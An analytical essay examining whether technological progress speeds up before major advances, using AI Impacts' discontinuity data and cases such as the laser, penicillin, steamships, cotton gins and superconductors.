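# Whether faster progress predicts a major technological advance, tested against nuclear weapons

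## What does it mean to say that progress speeds up before a major advance?

Technologies mostly improve in small steps, as when ships get a little faster or lamps a little brighter. Occasionally a major advance, such as the laser or powered flight, lets people do something they could not do before. Forecasters would like to know whether there are warning signs of such advances. One possible sign is that progress in a field tends to speed up in the years before a major advance.

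Rick Korzekwa put this idea forward in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022), a post for AI Impacts, a group that studies past technologies to inform expectations about artificial intelligence. The post lists four patterns: the first version of a new technology is nearly always poor, it improves quickly afterward, "rapid or accelerating progress" usually comes before it, and experts disagree about which approach will work until one does. Korzekwa did not claim to be the first to notice these patterns and pointed to an older book, Devendra Sahal's *Patterns of Technological Innovation*.

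He uses "major advance" to mean a discrete event that brings an important new capability or demonstrates a new principle of operation. Flight, the telegraph, nuclear weapons, the laser, penicillin and the transistor qualify. Record-breaking buildings and ships mostly do not, because people who had the money and wanted something large built them with existing materials and methods. He also excludes devices that only researchers have so far found useful, such as the interferometers that detect gravitational waves. He did not define the boundary rigorously, and he guessed that new evidence would lead him to narrow the class. That is reasonable for a first look, but narrowing the class whenever an exception turns up would make the claim impossible to refute.

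Korzekwa's post aimed to present the four patterns, not to justify them, and he had looked for counterexamples without any serious statistical analysis. He put the chance that at least one of the four was mostly wrong at roughly 50%. If that risk fell evenly and independently on all four, each would have about a 16% chance of being mostly wrong. The chance is probably higher for the speed-up beforehand, because he found it less robust and less striking than the fast improvement afterwards, which he had already described as less robust than the others. The size of the speed-up also varied widely from case to case, and he saw no clear cutoff for how much should count.

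### Jumps that shrank on inspection

Korzekwa noticed the pattern while working on AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), a search for abrupt jumps in the history of technology. The investigation defines a discontinuity as a jump above the earlier trend. Its size is the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to make the same progress, minus the years that actually passed. Suppose a metric had been rising by two units a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and has now jumped to 800. The earlier trend would have taken 100 years to add those 200 units, so the discontinuity is 100 minus 5, or 95 years.

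AI Impacts recorded a jump of more than ten years of progress as a discontinuity, and labelled it "large" if it was at least a hundred years. It labelled a discontinuity "robust" when a researcher judged that the new point clearly departed from an established trend, since a jump away from sparse or ragged data is not very surprising. Across 38 trends, it found 88 discontinuities from 63 events. Only ten of those events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust.

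The size of a discontinuity depends heavily on the earlier rate of progress. If progress in the example had already sped up to 20 units a year, the same leap would equal ten years of progress. Subtracting the five years that passed would leave a discontinuity of five years, which is below the threshold. Korzekwa often found that progress just before a famous event was fast enough to eliminate the suspected discontinuity or greatly shrink it, so his claim began as an explanation of why candidates failed.

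A major advance therefore need not be a discontinuity. Penicillin is on his list of major advances, yet the investigation found no discontinuity that it caused. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, had the impression that celebrated innovations were often not discontinuous. Large discontinuities are, by definition, cases where earlier progress was slow compared with the jump, so a list of only those would tend to make the speed-up look rarer than a list of major advances would.

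Neither list is a neutral sample. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* reports that researchers collected about ninety suggestions, many through a cash bounty and questions on Facebook and Quora, and some from image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. They had no formal selection procedure and pursued the suggestions that looked likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data.

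### Measuring a speed-up

A metric is a quantity used to measure progress, and a technology usually has more than one. For cotton gins, it could be the pounds of cotton one worker cleans in a day or the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth of cotton. A machine can greatly improve one and barely change the other, so a speed-up is always in a particular metric rather than in the technology as a whole.

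The growth rate is the proportional improvement per year, measured as the yearly change in the natural logarithm of performance. Dividing 0.693 by the growth rate gives the doubling time. The acceleration ratio is the growth rate in the period just before some date, divided by the growth rate in the equally long period before that. Here are three invented devices, with the ratio worked out at year 30 from the two preceding decades:

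| | Device A | Device B | Device C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance in year 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Year 10 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Year 20 | 400 | 400 | 300 |
| Year 30 | 800 | 1,600 | 400 |
| Growth rate, years 10 to 20 | 6.9% | 6.9% | 4.1% |
| Growth rate, years 20 to 30 | 6.9% | 13.9% | 2.9% |
| Doubling time, years 20 to 30 | 10 years | 5 years | 24 years |
| Acceleration ratio at year 30 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

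Device A doubles every ten years, gaining 100 units in its first decade, 200 in its second and 400 in its third. On a linear scale, its curve bends upward and seems to take off near the end, wherever the end happens to be. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the same points lie on a straight line because the rate of doubling hasn't changed. Device B does accelerate, and its line on the logarithmic scale gets steeper at year 20. Device C looks steady on the linear scale but is slowing down in proportional terms.

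Steady exponential growth like device A's is roughly what much of the research on technological change finds. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, write performance as

Q(t) = Q₀ exp{k(t − t₀)},

where Q₀ is performance at the starting time t₀ and k is the growth rate. They treat k as roughly constant over time within one technology, though very different between technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled the costs of 53 technologies as a random walk with drift, meaning a constant underlying rate with random shocks that accumulate. In such a model the growth rate over any particular decade is partly luck. Some decades will show an acceleration ratio well above 1 although the underlying rate never moved.

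However, the underlying rate of progress can also change. In a Santa Fe Institute working paper, Farmer, Gonzales and colleagues examined six long series on information technology, five of them going back to the nineteenth century, and could statistically reject steady exponential growth in all six. An apparent speed-up may therefore be a real change or just noise, and a short series often has too little data to distinguish them.

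The phrase "rapid or accelerating" is also loose. Singh and colleagues used patents to estimate improvement rates, which range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for a branch of network software. Of the two criteria, only acceleration could help predict when the next advance will come, because a field that has improved quickly for decades counts as "rapid" throughout that time.

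### Three readings of the claim

The historical reading is that most past major advances followed acceleration. This reading is the closest to Korzekwa's wording. It would be refuted if half or fewer of the advances on a fair list followed acceleration. One exception is only weak evidence against it, because "usually" leaves room for exceptions.

The predictive reading is that an acceleration makes a major advance more likely soon. Testing this requires both a list of advances and a set of control dates, which are dates with no major advance near them. If acceleration is just as common before control dates as before advances, the predictive reading is wrong, even if every advance in history followed an acceleration.

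Another reading, which could be called the all-clear reading, is that no major advance is near if progress has not accelerated. One well-documented advance after flat progress is enough to refute it, so the atomic bomb, which followed only small improvements in conventional explosives, challenges this reading more than the others. A weaker version is that an advance is only less likely when progress has not accelerated. The bomb would not refute this version, but testing it also requires control dates.

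Either the historical or the predictive reading can be true while the other is false. If acceleration preceded 90% of advances and also 90% of control dates, the historical reading would be true, but acceleration would not help predict an advance. If it preceded 20% of advances and 2% of control dates, most advances would occur without it, but an acceleration would still be strong evidence that one was coming. The strict all-clear reading is the most demanding of the three. If it held, acceleration would precede every advance, and would therefore also predict advances unless progress was always accelerating.

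Inferring the predictive reading from the historical one is a version of what statisticians call the prosecutor's fallacy. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) traces the name to a 1968 criminal case in California. A mathematics instructor had testified that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction because a small chance that an innocent person matches the description does not imply a small chance that a person who matches it is innocent.

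Boettiger and Hastings worked on ecology, where researchers look for rising variance and rising autocorrelation (the resemblance of each measurement to the one before) as signs that a lake or a fishery is close to collapse. They simulated populations under constant conditions, so that nothing was pushing any population towards a tipping point, and picked out 266 that had collapsed by chance. Variance and autocorrelation rose more often before those collapses than in a random sample of the simulations. This happened because a population has to drift far from its usual size to collapse by chance, and that drift looks like a warning sign.

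Starting from famous inventions and looking backwards selects cases in the same way. A lucky run of improvements could look like acceleration and also push a metric past the point where people start to speak of a major advance. The parallel is weaker for an invention like the laser, which worked on a new principle and was not just the last step of a lucky run. It is stronger where the advance consisted of existing machines crossing a threshold.

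### Misses, false alarms and the likelihood ratio

Weather forecasters faced the same problem in the nineteenth century. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the “Odds Ratio” for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, examines the tornado forecasts that Sergeant John Finley issued twice a day for regions east of the Rocky Mountains. In the table below, the signal is Finley's forecast and the event is a tornado, which correspond to an acceleration in progress and a major advance in technology.

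| | Event followed | No event followed |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | *a*, hit: 28 | *b*, false alarm: 72 |
| No signal | *c*, miss: 23 | *d*, correct all-clear: 2,680 |

A miss is a major advance with no acceleration before it, and a false alarm is an acceleration with no major advance after it. Finley claimed that his tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. His arithmetic was correct, but the figure was nearly meaningless because, as a critic named Gilbert pointed out in 1884, he would have scored 98.2% by never forecasting a tornado.

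The hit rate and the false alarm rate are more useful. The hit rate, a/(a + c), is the share of events that a signal preceded, here 0.549. The false alarm rate, b/(b + d), is the share of non-events that a signal preceded, here 0.026. Dividing the hit rate by the false alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio. Finley's was about 21, meaning he was about 21 times as likely to forecast a tornado when one was coming as when none was. Even so, only 28 of his 100 tornado forecasts came true, because tornadoes, like major advances, are rare.

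Doctors use the same quantity to interpret tests. According to *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, the odds after a test result equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that acceleration preceded 15 of 20 major advances and 30 of 200 control dates. The hit rate is 0.75 and the false alarm rate is 0.15, so the likelihood ratio is 0.75 divided by 0.15, or 5. If a field has a 5% chance of a major advance in the next decade, its odds are 1 to 19. Observing an acceleration raises them to 5 to 19, a chance of about 21%.

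*Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* defines the likelihood ratio for an absent signal as the share of events without a signal divided by the share of non-events without one. In the invented case, that is 0.25 divided by 0.85, or about 0.29, so a decade without acceleration lowers the chance from 5% to about 1.5%. This drop illustrates the softer all-clear reading. The strict reading requires *c* to be exactly zero.

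If acceleration had preceded 150 of the 200 control dates, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and seeing acceleration would not change the probability of an advance, even with the same 15 hits out of 20. Korzekwa's examples all belong in the left-hand column of the table. He gives no count of accelerations that led nowhere, so a likelihood ratio can't be calculated from his post. He did recognize that false alarms might be common, because progress on many metrics was accelerating over the two or three centuries from which most of his cases come. He thought it plausible that this alone explained the pattern, though he was not entirely convinced.

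### The speed-up that comes afterwards

Progress also tends to speed up after a major advance, and the evidence for this is somewhat better. Korzekwa reports that telecommunications performance doubled every six years before fibre optics and every two years after. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, rose by 0.41 kelvin a year until a new compound in 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year after that, according to AI Impacts. In Grace's review, the growth rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking. Computer hardware is an exception, since its performance followed a remarkably smooth trend through several changes in the underlying technology.

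A speed-up after an advance helps someone who has just seen the advance predict what comes next, but it gives no warning of the advance itself. It is easy to confuse with a speed-up before an advance, because one advance often follows another. Korzekwa uses Atlantic crossings as an example of both. Steam cut the time in which crossing speeds doubled from roughly 300 years to about 50, which illustrates a speed-up after an advance. Korzekwa also treats that century of fast progress in steamships as the period leading up to the transatlantic telegraph and the first transatlantic flight.

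The choice of date for an advance can also make the patterns harder to tell apart. First versions are usually poor, so years may pass between the first working device and the first useful one. A historian who dates the advance by the useful device will count the improvements in between as progress before the advance, even though the first working device prompted them.

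## How strong is the evidence in each historical case?

Korzekwa gives four examples of faster progress before a major advance: the laser, penicillin, the Haber process for turning nitrogen from the air into fertilizer, and the steamships that came before the first transatlantic telegraph and flight. Grace adds the cotton gin, and her review includes two cases that seem to point the other way. The strength of the evidence in each case depends on what improved beforehand, by how much and on which metric, and on whether the improvement helped bring about the advance or only came earlier.

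### The laser

The metric here is light intensity, the power a source can deliver to each square centimetre. Korzekwa reports that the intensity of the brightest artificial sources doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945. Grace gives a rate of about half a percent a year before the 1940s, or a doubling every 140 years.

The two figures conflict because they cover different periods. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity*, intensity grew by at most about 0.25% a year from 424 BC, when people were already lighting fires with burning glasses, to 1808, when Humphry Davy isolated magnesium, which burns very brightly. Over the whole stretch from 424 BC to 1943 it grew by about 0.4% a year. In 1943 came the argon flash, an explosively driven light for high-speed photography, which was worth roughly another 1,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. If the 0.4%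 describes the trend up to the flash and leaves out the flash itself, these rounded figures imply the rates in between:

| Period | Total improvement | Increase per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 424 BC to 1808 (magnesium) | 260-fold | 0.25% | 280 years |
| 1808 to 1936 (mercury arc lamp) | 47-fold | 3% | 23 years |
| 1936 to 1943 (argon flash) | 55-fold | 77% | 1.2 years |
| 1808 to 1943 as a whole | 2,600-fold | 6.0% | 12 years |

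The bottom row is close to Korzekwa's ten-year doubling. A calculation from temperatures gives a similar result. The power that a hot object radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, and the argon flash reached about 25,000 kelvin, against about 3,370 for burning magnesium, which implies a 3,000-fold difference in radiated power. So Grace's rate includes two slow millennia that Korzekwa's leaves out. Neither rate describes the decades before the laser very well, because about half of the doublings between 1808 and 1943 came in the last seven years.

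The same pages also differ on average growth from 1943 to 2008, which AI Impacts puts at 190% a year and Grace at 90%. Growth of 190% a year for 65 years would multiply intensity by about 10³⁰, but the best lasers are only about 10¹⁶ times as intense as the argon flash, so the lower figure must be closer to the truth. The higher one probably comes from reading a 1.9-fold yearly increase as 190% growth.

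The speed-up before the laser therefore looks real and large, though it rests on very few data points. Korzekwa inferred many of the intensities himself, and nobody else checked them. AI Impacts had the impression that arc lamps improved gradually from about 1800 to the 1930s but did not investigate thoroughly. The ancient baseline is also uncertain. Scientific American's *Extreme Light* credits the Greek mathematician Diocles with an ideal focusing mirror in about 200 BC. If people could already concentrate sunlight that well, progress over the next two thousand years was even slower, and the later speed-up was sharper.

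The timing fits the pattern less well. AI Impacts names no brighter source between the argon flash in 1943 and the first laser in 1960, so the record seems to have gone unbroken for 17 years. Comparing the 15 years before the laser with the 15 years before that gives an acceleration ratio of zero. With 25-year periods, the ratio is about 5, because the later period includes both the arc lamp and the flash.

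This gap also affects the finding that the laser was not a discontinuity. AI Impacts measured the laser against a trend that started with the 1936 lamp, so the earlier rate of progress was the 77% a year between the lamp and the flash. The laser came 17 years after the flash and had to be ten years ahead of the trend to count as a discontinuity. That required 27 years of progress at the earlier rate, or an improvement of about five million times, so even a laser a million times as intense as the flash would not have counted. Most of the "rapid progress" that made the laser look unsurprising therefore came from the flash, a single wartime device.

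That device contributed little to the laser. Theodore Maiman built the first working laser by shining a powerful electric flash lamp on a ruby rod, so better lamps helped, but he did not need explosives. The laser's closer ancestor was the maser, which amplifies microwaves as a laser amplifies light. Most of the work that led to the laser was in atomic physics, and the researchers did not prioritize intensity. Einstein had proposed the basic mechanism in 1917, and Charles Townes, one of the laser's inventors, thought someone could have built a laser by 1930. If anything gave warning in the late 1950s, it was probably maser research, which was producing so many papers that the journal *Physical Review* had announced it would stop accepting them.

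### Penicillin

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but the first patient did not receive it until 1941. Korzekwa places penicillin in a period of major improvements in public health and the treatment of bacterial infections, and singles out Salvarsan, an arsenic compound known as the "magic bullet". Doctors began using Salvarsan against syphilis in 1910. The usual treatment before then was mercury, which took years, killed many patients and did not obviously work.

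Salvarsan was a huge improvement, but it came 18 years before Fleming's discovery and 33 years before doctors first treated syphilis with penicillin. In between, doctors used related arsenic drugs together with bismuth. Showing that progress accelerated just before penicillin would require evidence that treatment improved faster in the 1920s or 1930s than it had before, since a leap in 1910 followed by smaller refinements would be a slowdown.

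The size of the next improvement depends on the metric. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) draws on a 1962 medical review by R. R. Willcox, which reported cure rates above 90% for patients who completed the arsenic and bismuth treatment. The equivalent rate for early penicillin was about 85% and later fell to 60%, so by that measure penicillin was no improvement. But the older treatment took about a year and had serious toxic effects, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received a curative dose. It would have cured around 23 of every 100 patients who started it. Penicillin treatment took about eight days and nearly everyone could finish it, so it would have cured between 60 and 85 of every 100.

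Only the data on deaths cover a long enough period to show a change of pace. US deaths from syphilis fell fastest around 1940, when a single drop equaled about five years of progress at the earlier rate. By June 1942 the country had made only enough penicillin to treat ten patients. Progress therefore sped up shortly before penicillin was widely available, on a metric that people often credit penicillin with transforming. The change was modest, however, and AI Impacts found the timing strange enough to suspect that it had misunderstood something.

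The only other cause it could find was a national campaign against syphilis that the US surgeon general, Thomas Parran, launched in 1938, with public education, blood tests and a network of clinics. The campaign could have saved lives by getting more people to take the existing drugs, which would not have brought penicillin any closer. The case series cannot show whether the campaign was the cause because it starts in 1941, only three years before penicillin was plentiful.

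The sulfa drugs are a better candidate than Salvarsan. Doctors began using them in the mid-1930s against a range of bacterial infections that had previously been hard to treat. They came too late to help Fleming discover penicillin, but they may have encouraged the later work that turned it into a medicine, since they showed that a drug could cure such infections inside the body. Whether they count as progress "before" penicillin depends on whether the advance dates from 1928 or 1941. They did little against syphilis, so any speed-up they caused would have to be measured in deaths from other infections, such as pneumonia.

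### The Haber process

Korzekwa dates the Haber process to 1920, after two rival processes from 1910 and 1912, the second more than twice as good as the first. Standard histories instead put Fritz Haber's laboratory demonstration in 1909 and the first industrial plant in 1913. If the demonstration is the advance, both rivals came after it on Korzekwa's dates, and the example fails. If the first plant is the advance, the rivals came only three years and one year before it, and after Haber had shown that his method worked.

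Korzekwa's dates for the rivals may also be too late. He does not name them, but the best-known alternatives, the electric-arc and cyanamide processes, were in industrial use before 1909. If all three processes were dated by their first plants, the rivals would again come first.

Even then, the example would show only the order of events, not whether progress accelerated. An acceleration ratio needs two growth rates, and two earlier processes provide only one. On Korzekwa's dates, that rate is a doubling in two years, or about 41% a year, which is rapid but not evidence of a speed-up. A proper series on the energy or cost of fixing a tonne of nitrogen might provide that evidence.

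### Steamships and the Atlantic telegraph

The first transatlantic telegraph cable carried messages in 1858. Korzekwa notes that it arrived during roughly a century of rapid progress in steamships, when crossing times fell by a factor of four. Steam did bring faster progress than sail. In *Time on the Crossing*, Hatton (2023) reports that the record steamship speed rose from 8.03 knots in 1838 to 26.06 knots in 1909, or about 1.7% a year. He also cites research on slave ships, whose average speed increased by only 0.3% to 0.5% a year between 1625 and 1861. Records and averages are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large.

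Most of this progress came after the cable. Only 20 of the 71 years between those two records fell before 1858. Ordinary passengers had benefited even less by then. Hatton matched departure and arrival dates for thousands of emigrant voyages from Liverpool to New York, and found that the average crossing took 41.7 days in 1853, 33.5 days in 1858, 16 days in 1869 and about eight days in 1913. Roughly three-quarters of that reduction came after the cable.

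Much of the fall in average voyage time also came from passengers switching from sail to steam. In 1858 the steamships in Hatton's sample averaged 15 days and the sailing ships 38. By 1869 the steamships were only a day faster and the sailing ships were no faster, but nearly everyone was travelling by steam.

Record speeds are a fairer measure of the technology, but they are a poor basis for an acceleration ratio in 1858. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* has dense data only from 1841, when its data on record-holding liners begin. For the three and a half centuries before that, it relies largely on a database of slave voyages, which yielded only three record trips, all suspiciously fast. The ratio would therefore compare the 17 well-documented years before 1858 with an earlier 17 years that have almost no data.

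The larger problem is that faster ships were very weak evidence that a telegraph cable was coming. Both can be measured by how fast they carried messages across the Atlantic, since every message between Europe and North America went by ship until 1858. But a ship's speed depends on its engines and hull, which have no effect on a telegraph signal. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*, the first cable was equal to 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate, so half a century of improving ships would have made it hardly less surprising.

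Ships and cables are indirectly connected. Growing trade may have encouraged investment in both, and ships laid the cables. The enormous *Great Eastern* laid the second cable in 1866, though Grace doubts that the job required so large a ship, since the first cable had been laid without it. Korzekwa's example also concerns speed, while the *Great Eastern* was useful because of its size.

Telegraphy itself would provide a better test. Telegraphs already worked on land, and shorter undersea cables came before the Atlantic one, including an 1856 cable across the Cabot Strait, off Newfoundland (Widdicombe, 2025). If the length of the longest working undersea cable grew at an increasing rate during the 1850s, that would support the pattern much better than the steamships do.

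The choice of metric also affects how big an advance the cable seems. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) multiplied the rate at which a system carries information by the distance it covers, and found no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015. The page has some uncorrected errors, which AI Impacts thinks probably do not affect that conclusion. The conclusion is plausible because the first cable was very slow. It took about 16 hours to send 98 words, and Grace estimates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

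### The cotton gin

Grace noticed that progress in cotton gins, which separate cotton fibre from the seeds, had sped up a great deal before Eli Whitney's famous gin of 1793. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* measured the pounds of cotton that one worker could clean in a day. Growth in this amount seems to have risen from about 0.05% to about 4% a year when a foot-powered gin arrived in 1747. The foot gin and Joseph Eve's 1788 machine each look like a jump of more than a thousand years of progress at earlier rates, while Whitney's gin was a jump of only 10 to 25 years.

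At 0.05% a year, a thousand years of progress is an improvement of only about 65%, so a single exaggerated report could produce one of those thousand-year jumps. The reports are poor evidence, mostly second- or third-hand claims from the eighteenth century. Each is dated by when the claim was made, so the machine it describes may be older. There is no plausible figure for Whitney's original design, only for improved copies from about two years later. AI Impacts thought it had very likely missed a lot of earlier data, and data on a few more machines could show steady growth instead of two jumps. Better data may be hard to find, because very few historians have seriously studied the gin itself, according to the research poster *Re-Evaluating the Cotton Gin in the Antebellum US South*.

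Even if the speed-up was real, it did not lead to Whitney's machine in any obvious way. The earlier gins all pinched the fibre off with rollers, and Eve's gin automated that process. Whitney used wire teeth to pull the fibre through a metal grate. The historian Angela Lakwete, whose book supplied much of the data, describes him as ignoring the recent machines and offering a replacement for the ordinary foot gin, which most planters still used. Eve's gin was expensive and unreliable, and foot gins remained in use until the 1860s. The record had risen much faster than the productivity of a typical plantation.

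Demand could explain why several improvements came close together. US cotton production was already growing rapidly when the data begin in 1790, and continued on much the same path after Whitney's gin. A booming market gives inventors a reason to work on the same bottleneck, whatever principle they use. One improvement could then predict another without contributing to it. The cotton gin fits this explanation quite well, but the productivity figures are too weak to confirm it.

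### Land speed records

In the land speed records, a new technology arrived after a long period of very slow progress. John Cobb set a record of 394 miles per hour in a piston-engined car in September 1947. His record stood for 16 years, until Craig Breedlove drove a jet-powered car at 407 miles per hour in 1963, an improvement of about 0.2% a year. The Lyncean Group recounts that Breedlove and his rival Art Arfons had pushed the record to just over 600 miles per hour by November 1965.

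AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds that the record rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before the second jet car, in 1964, and by 164 a year after it. The first jet car was barely faster than Cobb's and fell on the old trend. The result therefore depends heavily on how the advance is dated. If jet propulsion arrived in 1963, it followed near-stagnation and counts as a miss. If it is dated to the 600-mile-per-hour run of 1965, it followed a sharp acceleration, but that acceleration was entirely due to jet cars.

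The sport's rules are one reason this case is weaker as a counterexample. Breedlove's run was at first unofficial because his car had only three wheels and the engine did not drive them. In December 1964, the governing bodies agreed to recognize any vehicle that ran on wheels. Until then, the official record measured progress in only one kind of car, so a forecaster who followed it could have missed what jets could do.

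Air speed records gave a hint of this. AI Impacts found that they rose by 16 miles per hour a year before 1956 and by 129 a year from then on. Anyone who thought of putting a jet engine in a car could have seen that cars had plenty of room to improve. Grace suggests that in land speed, as in some other records, the new technology's own trend may have been visible for some time before it overtook the old one. This is a reasonable defence of the pattern, but with hindsight it is nearly always possible to find some related field that was speeding up.

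The jet car is also a debatable example of a major advance. It was a new way to propel a car, but few people have any use for driving at 600 miles per hour. The land speed measurements are much better than those for the cotton gin, but this exception may not belong on the list.

### The pyramid of Djoser

The contrast between slow progress before an advance and fast progress after it is more extreme for structure heights. In the figures Grace used, the tallest structures went from five metres to thirteen over about seven thousand years, or roughly 0.014% growth a year. In about 2650 BC, the Egyptians built the pyramid of Djoser, which stood 62.5 metres tall. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* puts the jump at about 9,000 years of progress. Within about a century, the Egyptians had built another pyramid 146.5 metres tall.

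The jump would still be large even if the height records were quite wrong. Grace wondered about the thirteen-metre record, which belongs to a flat-topped ziggurat, because the temple on top looks about as tall again. If the true height was 26 metres, Djoser's pyramid still represented thousands of years of progress. The slow progress beforehand is much less certain. A handful of records over seven millennia are too few to show whether builders improved quickly in the last fifty or hundred years before the pyramid, so a run-up as short as the one before the laser would not show up.

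As with jet cars, it is unclear whether the Pyramid of Djoser belongs among the cases. Korzekwa leaves out most record-breaking buildings because they usually needed only money and ambition. That reason applies less clearly to Djoser, which some regard as Egypt's earliest colossal stone structure. If building in stone on that scale was a new method, it should arguably count as much as a new kind of ship or lamp.

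The table gives each case a grade for how strongly it supports or contradicts the claim that progress sped up before the advance. The grades are based on the quality of the data, the timing, and any link between the earlier progress and the advance.

| Case | What happened beforehand | Same metric as the advance? | Did it lead to the advance? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser, 1960 | Light intensity rose about 55-fold from 1936 to 1943, then apparently stalled for 17 years | Yes | Flash lamps helped; the argon flash did not | Moderate support |
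| Penicillin, 1928 or 1941 | Salvarsan in 1910, sulfa drugs in the 1930s, faster fall in syphilis deaths around 1940 | Partly | Sulfa drugs may have encouraged its development | Weak support |
| Haber process, 1909 or 1913 | Two rival processes with doubtful dates and no earlier rate for comparison | Unclear | No sign of it | No support as it stands |
| Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Faster steamships, with most of the gains after 1858 | Yes for short messages, but a different technology | Ships laid the cable; their speed was irrelevant | Very weak support |
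| Cotton gin, 1793 | Apparent growth from 0.05% to 4% a year after 1747 | Yes | Probably not, though demand may have driven both | Weak support |
| Jet-powered cars, 1963 | Land speed record rose 3% in 16 years; air speed records sped up from 1956 | Flat on the same metric, faster on a related one | Jet engines came from aircraft | Moderate evidence against, if it counts as a major advance |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Record height rose from 5 to 13 metres in 7,000 years | Yes | No known link | Weak evidence against |

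## How much speeding up is enough to count?

The laser's acceleration ratio is zero when measured with 15-year periods and about 5 with 25-year periods. Korzekwa named no cutoff for the ratio, but one would be of little use while the result depends so much on the length of the periods.

Let P(t) be the record on some metric at time t, T the moment just before the advance, and w the length of each period, or window, in years. The acceleration ratio is

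R = ln[P(T) / P(T − w)] ÷ ln[P(T − w) / P(T − 2w)].

Each logarithm is a growth rate multiplied by w, which cancels because the windows are equally long. For device B in the earlier table, with ten-year windows ending in year 30, R is ln(1,600/400) divided by ln(400/200), which is 2. The formula uses the record on only three dates, so the result can change a lot if an improvement arrives just before one of them instead of just after.

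### Windows, scales and dates

A window short enough to match what people mean by "just before" an advance may contain no new records. Lengthening the window usually brings some in, but it can also mean counting improvements from decades earlier as part of the run-up.

The ratio also depends on whether gains are measured in logarithms or in absolute terms. For a rising record, dividing the absolute gain in the later window by the absolute gain in the earlier one always gives a higher ratio than using logarithms. Device A, which never speeds up, scores 1 with logarithms and 2 without them.

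The choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale also affects the size of a discontinuity. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* measures record times for travelling around the world on both scales. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of the earlier linear trend and 27.5 years ahead of the logarithmic one, so it met AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity only on the logarithmic scale. Sempere points out that the linear trend would eventually have predicted negative travel times, which is a good reason to prefer logarithms here.

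Someone also has to decide which event was the advance, as with penicillin and the jet-powered cars. A reader of Korzekwa's post gave the example of the steam engine, whose invention could date from Thomas Newcomen's engine in the eighteenth century or from steam-powered contraptions in antiquity.

### Superconductors

The record temperature for superconductors shows how much these choices matter. *Superconductivity in the A15 Structure* (Stewart, 2015) gives the records up to 1986, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* gives the last figure.

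| Year | Record temperature (kelvin) |
|---|---|
| 1933 | 10.3 |
| 1942 | 15.25 |
| 1952 | 15.98 |
| 1953 | 17.8 |
| 1954 | 18.05 |
| 1967 | 20.0 |
| 1971 | 20.3 |
| 1973 | 22.3 |
| 1974 | 23.2 (22.9 in another report) |
| 1986 | 35 |
| 1987 | 93 |

The 1986 material, which reached 35 kelvin, was a ceramic oxide that Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller made at IBM's laboratory near Zurich. The 1987 material, YBCO, was a related oxide. Either could be the major advance, because Korzekwa's definition accepts a new principle or a new capability. The 1986 oxide fits "new principle" better because it belonged to an unexpected class of materials, and Grace notes that physicists had understood the standard theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. YBCO fits "new capability" better. *High-temperature superconductivity* (Muller and Bednorz 1987) explains that the superconductors known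 by 1973 needed expensive liquid helium in practice. YBCO can be cooled with liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 kelvin and is much cheaper.

Here are the acceleration ratios at the end of 1985, just before the first oxide, and at the end of 1986, just before YBCO:

| Length of each window | Ratio before the 1986 oxide | Ratio before YBCO |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | None (no progress in either window) | None (no progress in the earlier window) |
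| 10 years | 0 | 1.6 |
| 15 years | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| 20 years | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| 25 years | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Progress had sped up before YBCO with every window length that gives a ratio, though only barely with 25-year windows. Whether it had sped up before the 1986 oxide depends on the window. The record had not improved for 11 years, so ten-year windows give a ratio of zero. Windows of 15 or 20 years give a ratio above 1 despite this gap, because they include the improvements of the late 1960s and early 1970s.

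With a cutoff of 2, smaller choices can also turn a failure into a success. By the end of 1986, other researchers had reached about 40 kelvin with a similar oxide. Using 40 kelvin instead of 35 raises the ten-year ratio before YBCO from 1.6 to 2.2. Using absolute gains instead of logarithms raises the 25-year ratio from 1.2 to 2.2.

The speed-up before YBCO was also a useful warning, but it gave only about a year's notice to anyone waiting for the record to rise faster. A group in Houston put the IBM oxide under pressure and reached 52 kelvin, which suggested that a modified oxide might pass 77 kelvin. By February 1987 newspapers were reporting 98 kelvin. The speed-up consisted entirely of the 1986 discovery and the work it prompted, so it is at least as good an example of progress speeding up after an advance as before one.

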